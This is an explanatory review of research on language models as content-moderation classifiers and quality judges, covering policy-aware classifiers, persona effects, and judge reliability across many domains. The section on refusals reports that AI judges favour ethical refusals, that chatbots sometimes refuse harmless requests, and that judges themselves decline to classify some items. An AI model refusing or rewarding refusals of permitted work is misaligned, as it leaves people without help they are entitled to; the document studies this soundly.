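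OpenAI explains that developers train traditional safety classifiers on thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content, and the classifiers infer the rules from those examples without being given the content policy itself. If the rules change, the developers have to retrain the classifier. A general model asked "Is this harmful?" isn't given the policy either, so it relies on what it learned about harm in training, which may not match a particular site's rules. *Shieldstral* (2026), which presents a small safety classifier, points out that material suitable for a cybersecurity research tool could be deeply harmful on a mental health platform.

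Newer classifiers read the policy along with the content. In October 2025, OpenAI released two such models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, based on its internal tool, Safety Reasoner. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares them with the general models they came from and with GPT-5. In the internal test, each model received several policies at once, and an item counted as correct only if the model labelled it correctly under every policy. The two public tests use F1, which is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision, the share of flagged items that are violations, and R is recall, the share of violations that the model flags.

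| Model | Correct under every policy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (general model) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |

A score of 46.3% can reflect fairly high accuracy on each policy, because a model that labelled each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time. Training the general model to apply policies raised its score by almost 14 points on the internal test but by less than 3 on the public ones. This may be because the public tests contain more familiar kinds of harm, for which a general model's own standard already works fairly well.

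OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads a policy and reasons about it. This reasoning also takes a lot of computation. In some launches, OpenAI devoted up to 16% of total computing power to safety reasoning, even though it uses small, fast classifiers to select some of the content for review.

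### Training a judge to answer the question in the policy

*Shieldstral* turns moderation into yes-or-no questions. The prompt contains an instruction, a question such as "Does this content promote violence?" and the content. The model's score comes from its logits for the two answers:

s = exp(yes) / (exp(yes) + exp(no))

Equal logits give a score of 0.5, which is also the threshold for flagging. A "yes" logit one point higher gives about 0.73.

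Much of the training data pairs the same text with different questions. For example, one message encourages someone to set fire to a place while people are asleep inside. The correct answer is "yes" to a question about encouraging violence and "no" to one about a related category of harm that the message doesn't involve. In the test data, a text about kidnapping is labelled "no" for physical violence, although it is clearly unsafe. A judge that flagged anything dangerous would fail such items. The 3-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 91.3% on this test, whose categories the developers designed separately from those used in training. Language models wrote the test texts, so real posts may be harder to classify.

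The instruction can also include a role line and scoring rules, such as "You are a strict safety moderator" followed by an order to flag borderline cases. In training, strict instructions mostly appeared with attempts to trick chatbots, while lenient ones appeared with data on response quality. The model may therefore associate "strict" with such attempts as well as with a lower threshold for flagging.

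Some classifiers also give reasons for their verdicts. *SingGuard* (2026) returns the title of the rule the content broke, and *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) has a slower mode that reasons through the policy before giving a verdict. This helps people check whether the verdict came from the policy. But the reasoning isn't a reliable record. OpenAI warns that its models' reasoning can include language that doesn't reflect the policy they were asked to interpret.

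The amount of detail in the policy matters too. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches the web and drafts a full policy from a short description of the subject. Two small models moderated more accurately with these drafts than with a bare definition or a set of examples. In several subject areas, the drafts did about as well as policies written by experts.

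A policy can also take the form of past decisions. The prompt in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* opens with "You are an expert content moderator" but also supplies the policy's labels, ten example posts for each type of violation and ten safe ones. The system in *Case as Judge* (2026) stores such precedents in a library and labels a new post by a vote among similar cases. When the policy changes, the platform edits the library without changing the model or prompt. In the test set of 50,000 posts, a policy change alters the correct label for 10,000. A judge would need to know which policy applied to label those posts correctly under both.

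### Seven systems and no definition of hate speech

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) measured how much moderation systems differ when they are given no policy. They tested four chat models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), the dedicated moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and Google's Perspective API, which scores toxicity. They gave the chat models no definition of hate speech because they wanted to see the models' own.

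The test used over 1.3 million sentences built from templates. Each hateful sentence combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a hateful phrase, and most added a call to hostility or harm. Every group appeared with the same phrases, so any difference in scores between groups could only come from the group's name.

Average scores for the hateful sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. The gap between systems depended on the target. OpenAI's moderation service averaged 0.417 for sentences about "woke people" and 0.814 for sentences about Christians, while Mistral's averaged 0.943 and 0.970. Across all seven systems, scores were highest for attacks based on sexual orientation (0.822), race (0.786) and gender (0.769), and lowest for attacks based on education (0.557) and on interests such as animal rights activism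 (0.500).

These scores are not directly comparable. Mistral's service flagged content above a score of about 0.63 and OpenAI's above about 0.40, so only OpenAI's would flag content scored at 0.5. The chat models had no fixed cutoff. Claude and GPT-4o flagged nearly all content containing the most severe slurs, whatever score they gave it.

The systems also disagreed about positive sentences. Claude gave scores between 0.855 and 0.998 to sentences that called Black people great people but used a racial slur for them, while OpenAI's moderation service gave them between 0.018 and 0.142. Mistral's service gave over 0.99 to positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's gave 0.03. A written policy could settle both cases by stating whether a slur, or praise for a hate group, breaks the rules by itself.

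Fasching and Lelkes didn't test whether a shared policy would make the systems agree more. They also had no human ratings, so the results show that the systems disagree but not which is right. The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* reports that they are now comparing the systems with human perceptions. The template sentences lack the coded language and context of real posts, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. Still, *xList-Hate* (2026) similarly concludes from other research that prompted models don't share a single, stable notion of hate speech.

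### Political personas

If a model falls back on its own standard when it has no policy, a persona may change that standard. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six open models. Each model first took the Political Compass Test, a 62-item questionnaire about economic and social attitudes, as each of 200,000 invented personas. The models then moderated content as the personas with the most extreme results.

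The personas had little effect on overall accuracy for most models. On 10,000 short texts, they raised the three text models' average accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points. On hateful memes, two of three models lost about a point or less, but the smallest Qwen model lost 6.5 points.

Although accuracy was stable, what the models flagged changed. Llama-3.1-70B labelled 31.5% of the texts as hate speech with authoritarian right-wing personas and 36.7% with libertarian left-wing ones. The published precision and recall figures imply that, per 10,000 texts, the left-wing personas flagged about 520 more, of which about 210 were hateful and 310 were not. The additional correct and incorrect flags nearly cancelled out, so accuracy fell by only one point, from 78.9% to 77.9%. A platform that checked only accuracy would miss the change in flagging.

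Civelli and colleagues then used 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups. Human annotators had labelled all of them hateful, so a perfect judge would flag 100%.

| Target of the attack | Llama-3.1-8B: left persona | Llama-3.1-8B: right persona | Llama-3.1-70B: left persona | Llama-3.1-70B: right persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 54.8% | 41.5% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| Left-wingers | 60.5% | 42.0% | 61.2% | 41.4% |
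| Republicans | 51.2% | 40.6% | 55.5% | 68.0% |
| Right-wingers | 56.6% | 42.5% | 63.1% | 75.9% |

With left-wing personas, the smaller model flagged more attacks regardless of the target. The larger model flagged more attacks on its persona's own side, whether left or right. Qwen2.5-32B showed the same partisan pattern as the larger model, but three models are too few to show that size causes it.

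Adjusting the threshold could correct much of the smaller model's shift, because the shift is in the same direction for every target. But no single threshold can correct the larger model's partisan pattern, because lowering it to catch more attacks on Republicans would also flag more attacks on Democrats.

The study used extreme personas to make differences easy to see, and a company is unlikely to give its moderator such a persona. The study also didn't compare the personas' verdicts with those of real people on the left and right.

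### Personality types

Personas with no political content can have even larger effects. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) used the 16 types of the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), a popular personality questionnaire with limited scientific support. Each type has four letters, such as ENFP. The third letter is F for people who decide by feeling and T for people who decide by thinking. The researchers gave four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters a type and its description, then asked whether a text was hate speech, without defining the term in the prompt.

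Qwen2.5-7B labeled about 20,600 tweets that were either hateful or merely offensive, using different personas. Its labels under the ENFP and ESFP personas, personality types that differ by a single letter, disagreed on 63% of the tweets. With the ESFP persona, the logit for "yes" was higher than the logit for "no" on every tweet, so the model labeled them all hate speech and no longer separated hateful tweets from offensive ones. Other pairs of personas disagreed much less, and INTJ and ISTJ disagreed on only 8%.

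Yuan and colleagues also asked 293 people, mostly students and researchers, to label 20 tweets and report their own personality type. ESFPs flagged 67.5% of the tweets and a few types flagged under half, but rates varied much less across the human types than across the personas on Qwen2.5-7B. Feeling types tended to flag more tweets than thinking types, whereas all four models showed the opposite pattern, with higher "yes" logits for thinking personas.

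The survey averaged about 18 people per personality type and used only 20 tweets, so it gives at best a rough picture of human differences. It is still reason to doubt that a model assigned a personality judges content as people with that personality do. The model may be responding to the stereotype in the description.

### Using personas to represent people who disagree

Atil, Passonneau and Mehrabi (2026), in *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling*, instead used personas to predict how particular groups of people would rate a post, and they had those groups' actual ratings to check the predictions against. Their data covered eight combinations of gender and race, such as Asian men and Black women. The share of posts rated offensive ranged from 36.6% among Asian men to 65.4% among Hispanic women. The groups rated different numbers of posts,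 however, so some of that gap may come from the posts themselves.

Telling the model to imagine how it would feel as a member of a group usually brought its labels closer to that group's. The comparison prompt also gave the model a role, "expert in linguistic analysis", so the gain is relative to that role rather than to no role. Longer descriptions of a group's values and automatically improved prompts did even better on average, but no method was best for every group and model.

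The persona prompts failed for Hispanic women. This group had called the most posts offensive, but the prompts made the models call fewer posts offensive. The prompts may also have given conflicting instructions, since they defined a toxic post as one that could offend anyone and then asked how one particular person would feel.

Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, tested a similar idea on individuals. The judge read a person's profile and predicted which of two responses that person had preferred or given. GPT-4, the best of four models, was right 72.5% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The average includes 94.6% on a Reddit dataset where one option openly reflected the profile. GPT-4 was right 63.5% of the time on survey opinions and 59.1% on emotional responses to news stories.

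Dong and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to the profiles, which often lack the relevant facts. For example, knowing that someone is a doctor doesn't reveal their favourite drink. Human annotators had the same trouble, answering 63.3% of 300 survey questions correctly from the profiles, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4.

One of their tests suggests that a judge can also score well while making little use of the persona. On preferences between chatbot replies, GPT-4 was right about 73% of the time whether it saw the full profile or only the least informative item in it. It may have picked the reply that most people would like. On the survey questions, however, the full profile improved accuracy by almost 5 points.

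Asking the judge how certain it was helped identify reliable predictions. When GPT-4 reported a certainty of at least 80 out of 100, it was right 80.4% of the time on survey opinions and 90.8% on chatbot replies. But it was that certain about only 16% of the survey questions and 12% of the chatbot comparisons, so most items had no dependable verdict.

### Distortion or honest disagreement?

Civelli and colleagues see personas as a risk because they bring partisan bias into a system that presents itself as neutral. A platform with one published set of rules should give its users the same verdict whatever persona the judge is assigned. On this view, every label that changes with the persona is a sign that the judge has stopped applying the rules.

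Atil and colleagues assume that offensiveness has no single correct label, since people with different backgrounds react differently to the same words. If so, a prompt without a persona also reflects somebody's view, though whose view is left unspecified. The results of Fasching and Lelkes lend this some support, because seven systems without personas did not share a common standard that a persona could distort.

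The two positions conflict less if we consider how the verdict will be used. Deciding whether to remove a post means applying a rule, and a political or personality persona doesn't help the judge do that and may lead it to misapply the rule. A persona may help predict how a group would react to a post, but the prediction still has to be checked against the group's own ratings. Personas got the direction wrong for thinking and feeling types and for Hispanic women, so disagreement between personas is poor evidence of how real people disagree.

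Platforms can also consider group differences when they write the policy that the judge applies. If a term offends the people it describes but few others, the platform can decide whether to ban it and record that decision in the policy. People can then see and challenge the decision, which is harder when it depends on how a model simulates a Hispanic woman.

### Refusals in a quality contest

A quality assessor has no moderation policy, but it may still have to compare one chatbot's refusal of a harmful request with another chatbot's answer. Pasch (2025) studied such comparisons in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*. The data came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users see two anonymous chatbots' replies to their own prompt and vote for the better one or a tie.

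Pasch had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same 49,938 pairs of replies, taken from conversations with a single prompt. Both models used the impartial-judge prompt from Zheng and colleagues, which lists helpfulness but not safety among its six factors. A trained classifier with 88% accuracy sorted the replies by type, including ethical refusals, which give a moral, legal or safety reason for declining, and technical refusals, which cite a limitation such as having no access to current news.

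| Type of refusal | Judge | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Users | 8% | 51% | 41% | 14% |
| Ethical | GPT-4o | 31% | 50% | 19% | 38% |
| Ethical | Llama 3 70B | 27% | 58% | 15% | 32% |
| Technical | Users | 16% | 46% | 39% | 26% |
| Technical | GPT-4o | 27% | 59% | 14% | 31% |
| Technical | Llama 3 70B | 24% | 66% | 9% | 27% |

Ethical refusals won nearly four times as often with GPT-4o as with users. Part of that gap comes from ties, which users chose far more often for every kind of reply. GPT-4o's loss rate for ethical refusals was almost the same as the users', so the difference is mainly that GPT-4o picked the refusal where users chose a tie. The last column, calculated from the others, excludes ties. There the gap shrinks to 38% against 14% for ethical refusals and nearly disappears for technical ones. Ordinary answers won about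 half of their non-tied comparisons with all three judges.

Pasch also estimated the effect of a refusal after adjusting for the reply's length, its similarity to the prompt and whether the other chatbot refused. An ethical refusal lowered the reply's chance of winning by 32 percentage points when users judged, 12 when GPT-4o judged and 23 when Llama judged. A technical refusal lowered it by 20 points with both users and GPT-4o, and by 29 with Llama. Ethical refusals therefore lowered the chance of winning more than technical ones did when users judged, but less when either model judged.

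### Safety training as the proposed cause

Pasch suggests that the models favour ethical refusals because of their own safety training. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, often by rewarding refusals that people or other models approve of. A model trained this way may then treat a refusal as a sign of a good reply when it acts as a judge. The models did not favour technical refusals more than users did, which supports this explanation, because a general preference for short, formal replies that set a limit should have applied to those too.

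As Pasch acknowledges, the study doesn't prove that safety training causes judges to favor ethical refusals, because it compares finished models without observing or varying their training. Ethical and technical refusals also respond to different prompts. A request that draws an ethical refusal from one chatbot may draw a dangerous answer from the other, and the judge may be marking down the dangerous answer instead of rewarding the refusal. Pasch adjusts for whether the other chatbot refused, but not for whether its answer was harmful. A more direct test would have the same model judge the same pairs of responses before and after its safety training.

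Human preferences are the usual standard for checking a judge, but the voter here is the person who made the request, so the gap between the users' votes and the models' verdicts may not be the models' error. Somebody who asks for help with harassing a colleague will probably prefer the chatbot that helps, and the colleague who would be harmed doesn't vote. Pasch also points out that a service may have legal duties, or users who are children. Children may need a refusal that an adult volunteer on a comparison site would find annoying.

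The models' preference isn't necessarily right either, because chatbots sometimes refuse harmless requests and a judge that favours ethical refusals may reward that mistake. If developers then train the next chatbot on the judge's verdicts, it could learn to refuse more, and a later judge built from it could favour refusals even more strongly. Pasch raises this feedback loop as a risk but didn't measure it.

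### How newer models refuse

The Chatbot Arena figures may not apply to current chatbots, because the way models refuse has changed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and sorted the refusals by reason and wording. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. Across all 16 models, 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason, as did 92% of those from Claude Opus 4.6. Apologies appeared in over 90% of refusals from OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024, but in at most 4% by early 2026. In 39% of refusals, the model supplied a safer alternative in the same reply.

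These changes could widen or narrow the gap between users and judges. Users may dislike being told their request was wrong, but they may welcome a useful alternative. Li and colleagues examined only the text of the refusals, so their results don't show which replies users or judges would prefer.

They do show that a newer model can recognise a refusal accurately when it has detailed instructions. GPT-5.5 received definitions of each category and 25 worked examples. On 100 replies, it agreed with human labels 95% of the time on whether the chatbot had complied and 94% of the time on the reason for refusing, with a kappa of 0.86 for both. Recognising a refusal is a narrower task than deciding whether the refusal was better than an answer, and the definitions left less room for the judge's own preferences about what a chatbot should do.

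The judge may also refuse. GPT-5.5 declined to classify about 0.5% of the replies, and in the study by Fasching and Lelkes, Mistral Large often declined to score sentences with slurs. If a program drops those items without reporting it, the results will leave out some of the worst content, which is what a moderator most needs to catch.

A quality prompt could reduce the ambiguity by specifying which requests the chatbot should refuse and including a separate score for how well it refuses. A chatbot can be right to refuse but do it badly, and a single score for "helpfulness" gives the judge no clear way to record this. For example, in the study by Li and colleagues, about 40% of refusals on suicide and self-harm described the request as morally wrong, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude.

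## Which kinds of content do model judges rate reliably?

Model judges come close to human raters when they check whether a summary matches its article, and a recent model given detailed definitions can classify refusals almost as people do. Judges are much less reliable at assessing students' mathematics, checking whether code works and deciding which research proposal is better. A judge's apparent accuracy also depends on how much people agree about the same items, so its score means little without that human baseline.

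### The same judges on 20 datasets

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, compared 11 models with human raters on 20 datasets, which together hold over 70,000 rated items. Most of the prompts reused the instructions that the human raters had received. The study measured agreement on labels with Cohen's kappa and agreement on graded scores with Spearman's rank correlation. Where several people had rated each item, it estimated a human baseline by comparing individual raters with the group's combined verdict. These are some of the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o:

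| Content | Measure | GPT-4o | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency of summaries (QAGS) | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| News summaries, four qualities (NewsRoom) | Rank correlation | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Recipes, six qualities | Rank correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| English–German translation (2020) | Rank correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Everyday dialogue (DailyDialog) | Rank correlation | 0.69 | 0.79 |
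| Chatbot dialogue, four qualities (Persona Chat) | Rank correlation | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES-990) | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

GPT-4o nearly matched the baseline on summaries and exceeded it on recipes, but fell far below it on Persona Chat. A model can exceed the baseline because the baseline describes a typical individual, and the model may agree with the group's verdict more than one person does.

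Model judges did worst on safety. Many models refused to answer or gave an explanation instead of a rating, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced those invalid responses with random ones. Random answers pull kappa towards zero, so they can't explain GPT-4o's kappa of −0.24. GPT-4o and the human raters must have disagreed systematically about what was unsafe.

No model was best at everything. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.34 when judging whether sentences were grammatically acceptable, while the much smaller Mixtral-8x7B had 0.55. All the models agreed more with non-experts than with experts on graded scores. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up, but they call this speculative.

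### Why the scores don't line up across datasets

It is tempting to read down the GPT-4o column and conclude that the model judges recipes better than translations. But a correlation depends on how varied the items are as well as on how good the judge is. Suppose a judge's score is the human score plus a random error. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two is then

r = σ(H) / √(σ(H)² + σ(E)²)

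where σ(H) is the standard deviation of the human scores and σ(E) is that of the errors. If σ(E) is 1 point and the human scores have a standard deviation of 2, r is 0.89. If the items are more alike and the human scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, r falls to 0.45, although the judge makes errors of the same size. Rank correlations behave similarly.

GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings of English–German translations was 0.63 on the 2020 data but 0.22 on the 2023 data. The translations in the later set may have been closer in quality, which would lower the correlation even if GPT-4o judged them just as well. The rating methods may also have changed.

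A model judge's agreement score is easier to interpret alongside a human baseline from the same dataset, because a narrow range of quality lowers human agreement too. Comparing a judge's 0.59 on news summaries with a human baseline of 0.62 on the same summaries is therefore more informative than comparing it with the judge's 0.63 on translations.

### Summaries and dialogue

The strong result on factual consistency also holds for newer judges. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) tested three open-weight models: Llama-3.1-70B, a Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-32B. One of its datasets, SummEval, has 1,700 summaries that three experts each scored from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including factual consistency. On that quality, the experts' agreement with one another, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.798, and the best agreement between a model and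 the experts was 0.726.

On fluency, the experts agreed moderately with each other, with an alpha of 0.588, but the models' agreement with them was low and sometimes negative. On relevance, the experts' alpha was only 0.398.

The baseline also depends on which humans give the ratings. Agreement between the experts and the crowdworkers was at most 0.247 on each of the four qualities, so a judge that matched one group closely would have to disagree with the other.

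For dialogue, Haldar and Hockenmaier used 761 chatbot comparisons, each with at least two human votes, from MT-Bench, the test that Zheng and colleagues introduced with their judge prompt. They measured agreement with alpha, which corrects for chance. The human raters' alpha with one another was 0.478, while Qwen3-32B reached 0.426 with the humans, GPT-4 0.396 and Llama 0.239. GPT-4 fell short of the human baseline here, but it had matched that baseline in the original study, which used raw agreement and a larger set of votes.

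### Code and descriptions of code

Judges have more trouble deciding whether code works. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions, with a description of what each should do. The models' verdicts were checked against automated tests, so this part has no human baseline. The researchers first removed any problem whose tests an empty or dummy function could pass.

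GPT-4-turbo, the best judge overall, had a kappa of 0.21 with the test results on Java and 0.10 on Python. On Java, it accepted 72% of the working functions and 50% of the faulty ones. On Python, it accepted 46% of the working functions and 35% of the faulty ones. The judges could not run the code and had no correct solution to compare it with.

A follow-up test used 332 functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had both correctly accepted. Crupi and colleagues made one copy of each with a bug and another with a harmless change, such as a renamed variable. GPT-4-turbo rejected 97% of the Python copies with bugs but also 36% of those with harmless changes, so it may have rejected some of the buggy copies only because it tends to reject altered code.

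Crupi and colleagues also report that the judges underrate code written by people. GPT-4-turbo rejected about 47% of the human-written Java functions, all of which pass the tests, compared with 28% of all working Java functions. The researchers suggest that human code looks less natural to a model. Problem difficulty could also explain the gap, because the human solutions cover every problem, while the models' working solutions probably cover mostly the easier ones.

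In the other half of the study, nine people with degrees in computing rated 1,163 short descriptions of functions from 1 to 5, with three raters for each description. The table compares the alpha among the human raters with the alpha between GPT-4-turbo and the humans' median score.

| Quality | Java: people | Java: GPT-4-turbo | Python: people | Python: GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers what the code does | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
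| Conciseness | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Fluency and understandability | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

GPT-4-turbo came closest to the human raters when judging whether the description covered what the Python code does. As in the exam study, comparing the model with a combined human rating makes its ratings look somewhat better than they are. But GPT-4-turbo is several generations old, and current models would probably do better on both tasks.

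### Mathematics by students

Newer models don't always solve the problem. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four recent models mark 224 answers by high-school students to 14 exam problems on topics such as trigonometry and derivatives. Each judge saw the problem, a reference solution with marks for each step, and the student's answer. For comparison, models playing students wrote another 224 solutions. Experts marked both sets by the same process, and their marks served as the correct scores.

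| Marker | Student work: exact score | Student work: off by 2 or more points | Model-written work: exact score | Model-written work: off by 2 or more points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 57.8% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 67.6% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 51.6% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 37.4% | 43.4% |
| Second human marker (50 answers) | 82.0% | 0% | – | – |

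These results look especially poor next to the human baseline. A second person gave the same score on 41 of 50 answers and was never off by 2 points, so ambiguous marking rules can't explain most of the judges' errors. In the computer-vision exam, by contrast, the best judges did better than the human baseline.

Mao and colleagues examined the 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro's score was off by at least 2 points. In 26 cases, the model misjudged how serious an error was, often giving partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. In 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic, such as a missing condition. The other 18 involved skipped steps or unusual formatting.

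Students' work may be harder to mark than model-written work because it is less predictable. The next step in a faulty solution was more predictable for a small model, Qwen3-8B, when a model had written the solution (0.33 on average) than when a student had (0.11). Changing the surface style of the text did not close the gap in marking accuracy.

The gap may have other causes. The students' answers were handwritten and went through text recognition, so some transcription errors may have survived the corrections. The model-written solutions would also have been easier to score if more of them were completely right. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a small gap on the measure of serious errors because it graded both kinds of work badly.

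Bavaresco and colleagues found the opposite, that models agreed with people more about human-written text than about machine-written text. But their human and machine texts came from different datasets, and those datasets also differed in the task and the property judged. *RealMath-Eval* used the same problems and marking rules for both, so it is the better test of how authorship affects the judges' reliability, at least in mathematics.

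### Medical answers

In the clinical study, reliability depended heavily on the property being judged. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected three answers to each of 100 questions from real patients, one each from a physician, GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-405B. Three physicians rated each answer for correctness, relevance and whether it communicated risks. When they rated whole answers, their agreement was 0.74 on correctness, 0.71 on relevance and only 0.24 on risks. GPT-4o agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another on correctness and relevance, and sometimes better, but its agreement with them on risks was low.

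Risks may be harder to rate because the rater has to notice what is missing. If a reply about paracetamol gives the correct dose but doesn't mention liver damage, nothing in it is false, so the rater has to decide whether it should have included the warning.

GPT-4o's high agreement with the physicians on correctness doesn't show that it would catch a rare dangerous answer, such as the 8-gram dose. The physicians rated most of the models' answers as correct, and the study measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which assumes that a rater guessing at random would choose each option equally often. Suppose 90% of the answers are correct, and a judge calls all of them correct without reading them. With three options, its Randolph's kappa is (0.90 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.85, while its Cohen's kappa is 0.

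When the physicians rated one sentence at a time instead of whole answers, their agreement rose to about 0.9 on correctness but fell to about 0.3 on relevance, which often depends on the rest of the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the physician-written answers averaged 0.78 for correctness when rated whole and 0.99 when rated by sentence. Bologna and colleagues suspect that the raters gave whole physician-written answers lower scores because they were shorter than the models' answers. If GPT-4o also prefers longer answers, some of its agreement with the physicians is a shared bias.

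### Style and creative qualities

There is less evidence on style. In the comparison of 20 datasets, every model's ratings correlated weakly with people's when the question was how engaging a text was. GPT-4-turbo also agreed less with people on the conciseness and fluency of code descriptions than on their content. The recipes are an exception, perhaps because recipes have a standard form, which makes it easier to say what a good one looks like.

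None of these studies tested stories or poems. A judge that rates recipes well may still be poor at recognising an original plot, and we can't infer how a judge would rate a novel from its weak agreement on how engaging a chatbot is.

### Text in different languages

Judges can agree with people about equally well in several major languages. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared its pairwise judge with one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese, on roughly 100 comparisons per language. Kappa was 0.657 for English, 0.627 for Korean and 0.646 for Chinese. When neither the judge nor the person called a tie, they picked the same winner 88% to 93% of the time. Each language had only one annotator, so there is no measure of how often two people would agree with each other. All three languages also have plenty of text online, so the result may not hold for languages with less.

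Fu and Liu tested whether a judge gives the same verdict when the same answer appears in another language. They gave five models the reference answers from five parallel datasets covering 25 languages, so the right verdict was always "correct". They treated each language as a separate rater and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters and averaged about 0.3. The verdicts agreed more with the English ones for languages such as Spanish and German than for languages with less training text, such as Telugu. Larger models and models trained on many languages were not reliably more consistent.

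These kappas also show that the coefficient can be misleading when one verdict dominates. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.67% of the answers on a question-answering dataset, with a kappa of 0.14. GPT-4o accepted only 65.57% of the reference summaries on another dataset, with a kappa of 0.54, the highest in the study. These figures imply that GPT-3.5 gave matching verdicts in two languages about 96% of the time, and GPT-4o about 79%. GPT-3.5 has the lower kappa because two judges that each accept answers at that rate would agree about 95% of the time by chance.

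Neither the coefficient nor raw agreement is enough to show that a judge is reliable on these datasets, because the datasets contain no wrong answers. A judge that accepted everything would be perfectly consistent and score 100% for accuracy. Fu and Liu's test can reveal a judge whose verdicts change between languages, but not one that is too lenient in all of them.

### Research proposals

Rating research ideas is difficult even for specialists. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers rated each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

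Before the discussions, a researcher's preferences matched those of the other pair only 53% of the time, little better than guessing. After the discussions, agreement was 68% on the judgments that researchers felt strongly confident about. The final test kept only the 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher had judged with strong confidence and scored at least 2 points apart.

Baig and colleagues estimated human accuracy on those pairs at 77%. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the team randomly drew one score for each proposal from researchers outside the original discussion pair and checked which proposal scored higher. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. The models ranged from about 41% to 60%, and only Anthropic's Fable 5, at 60%, did better than random guessing could plausibly explain. With so few pairs, each model's result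 is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction.

Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, but more computation didn't consistently help the other models tested. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, although Baig and colleagues place both among the leading models on general benchmarks for AI agents.

Each proposal responded to a question about a research problem. Some of the errors arose because the models focused on how well the proposal answered that question, which the rubric told raters not to do. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the other 74 pairs. If that figure and its overall 60% come from the same setup, it agreed with them on only about a quarter of the 18.

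A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the commenter noted that Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search. The test measures agreement with researchers' preferences, not whether the preferred projects would have succeeded.

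### Consistent verdicts and correct verdicts

A judge that gives the same verdict on every run can still be wrong, but inconsistency limits how accurate a judge can be. If two runs label 20% of items differently, and each item has only one correct label, at least one run is wrong on each of those items, so the average error rate of the two runs is at least 10%.

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran each of their judges three times with the same prompt. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the chatbot comparisons. On the other 38.7%, at least one verdict must have differed from the human majority, so its average error rate had to be at least 13%. It was actually 28%, which means that many of its errors can't be explained by changes between runs.

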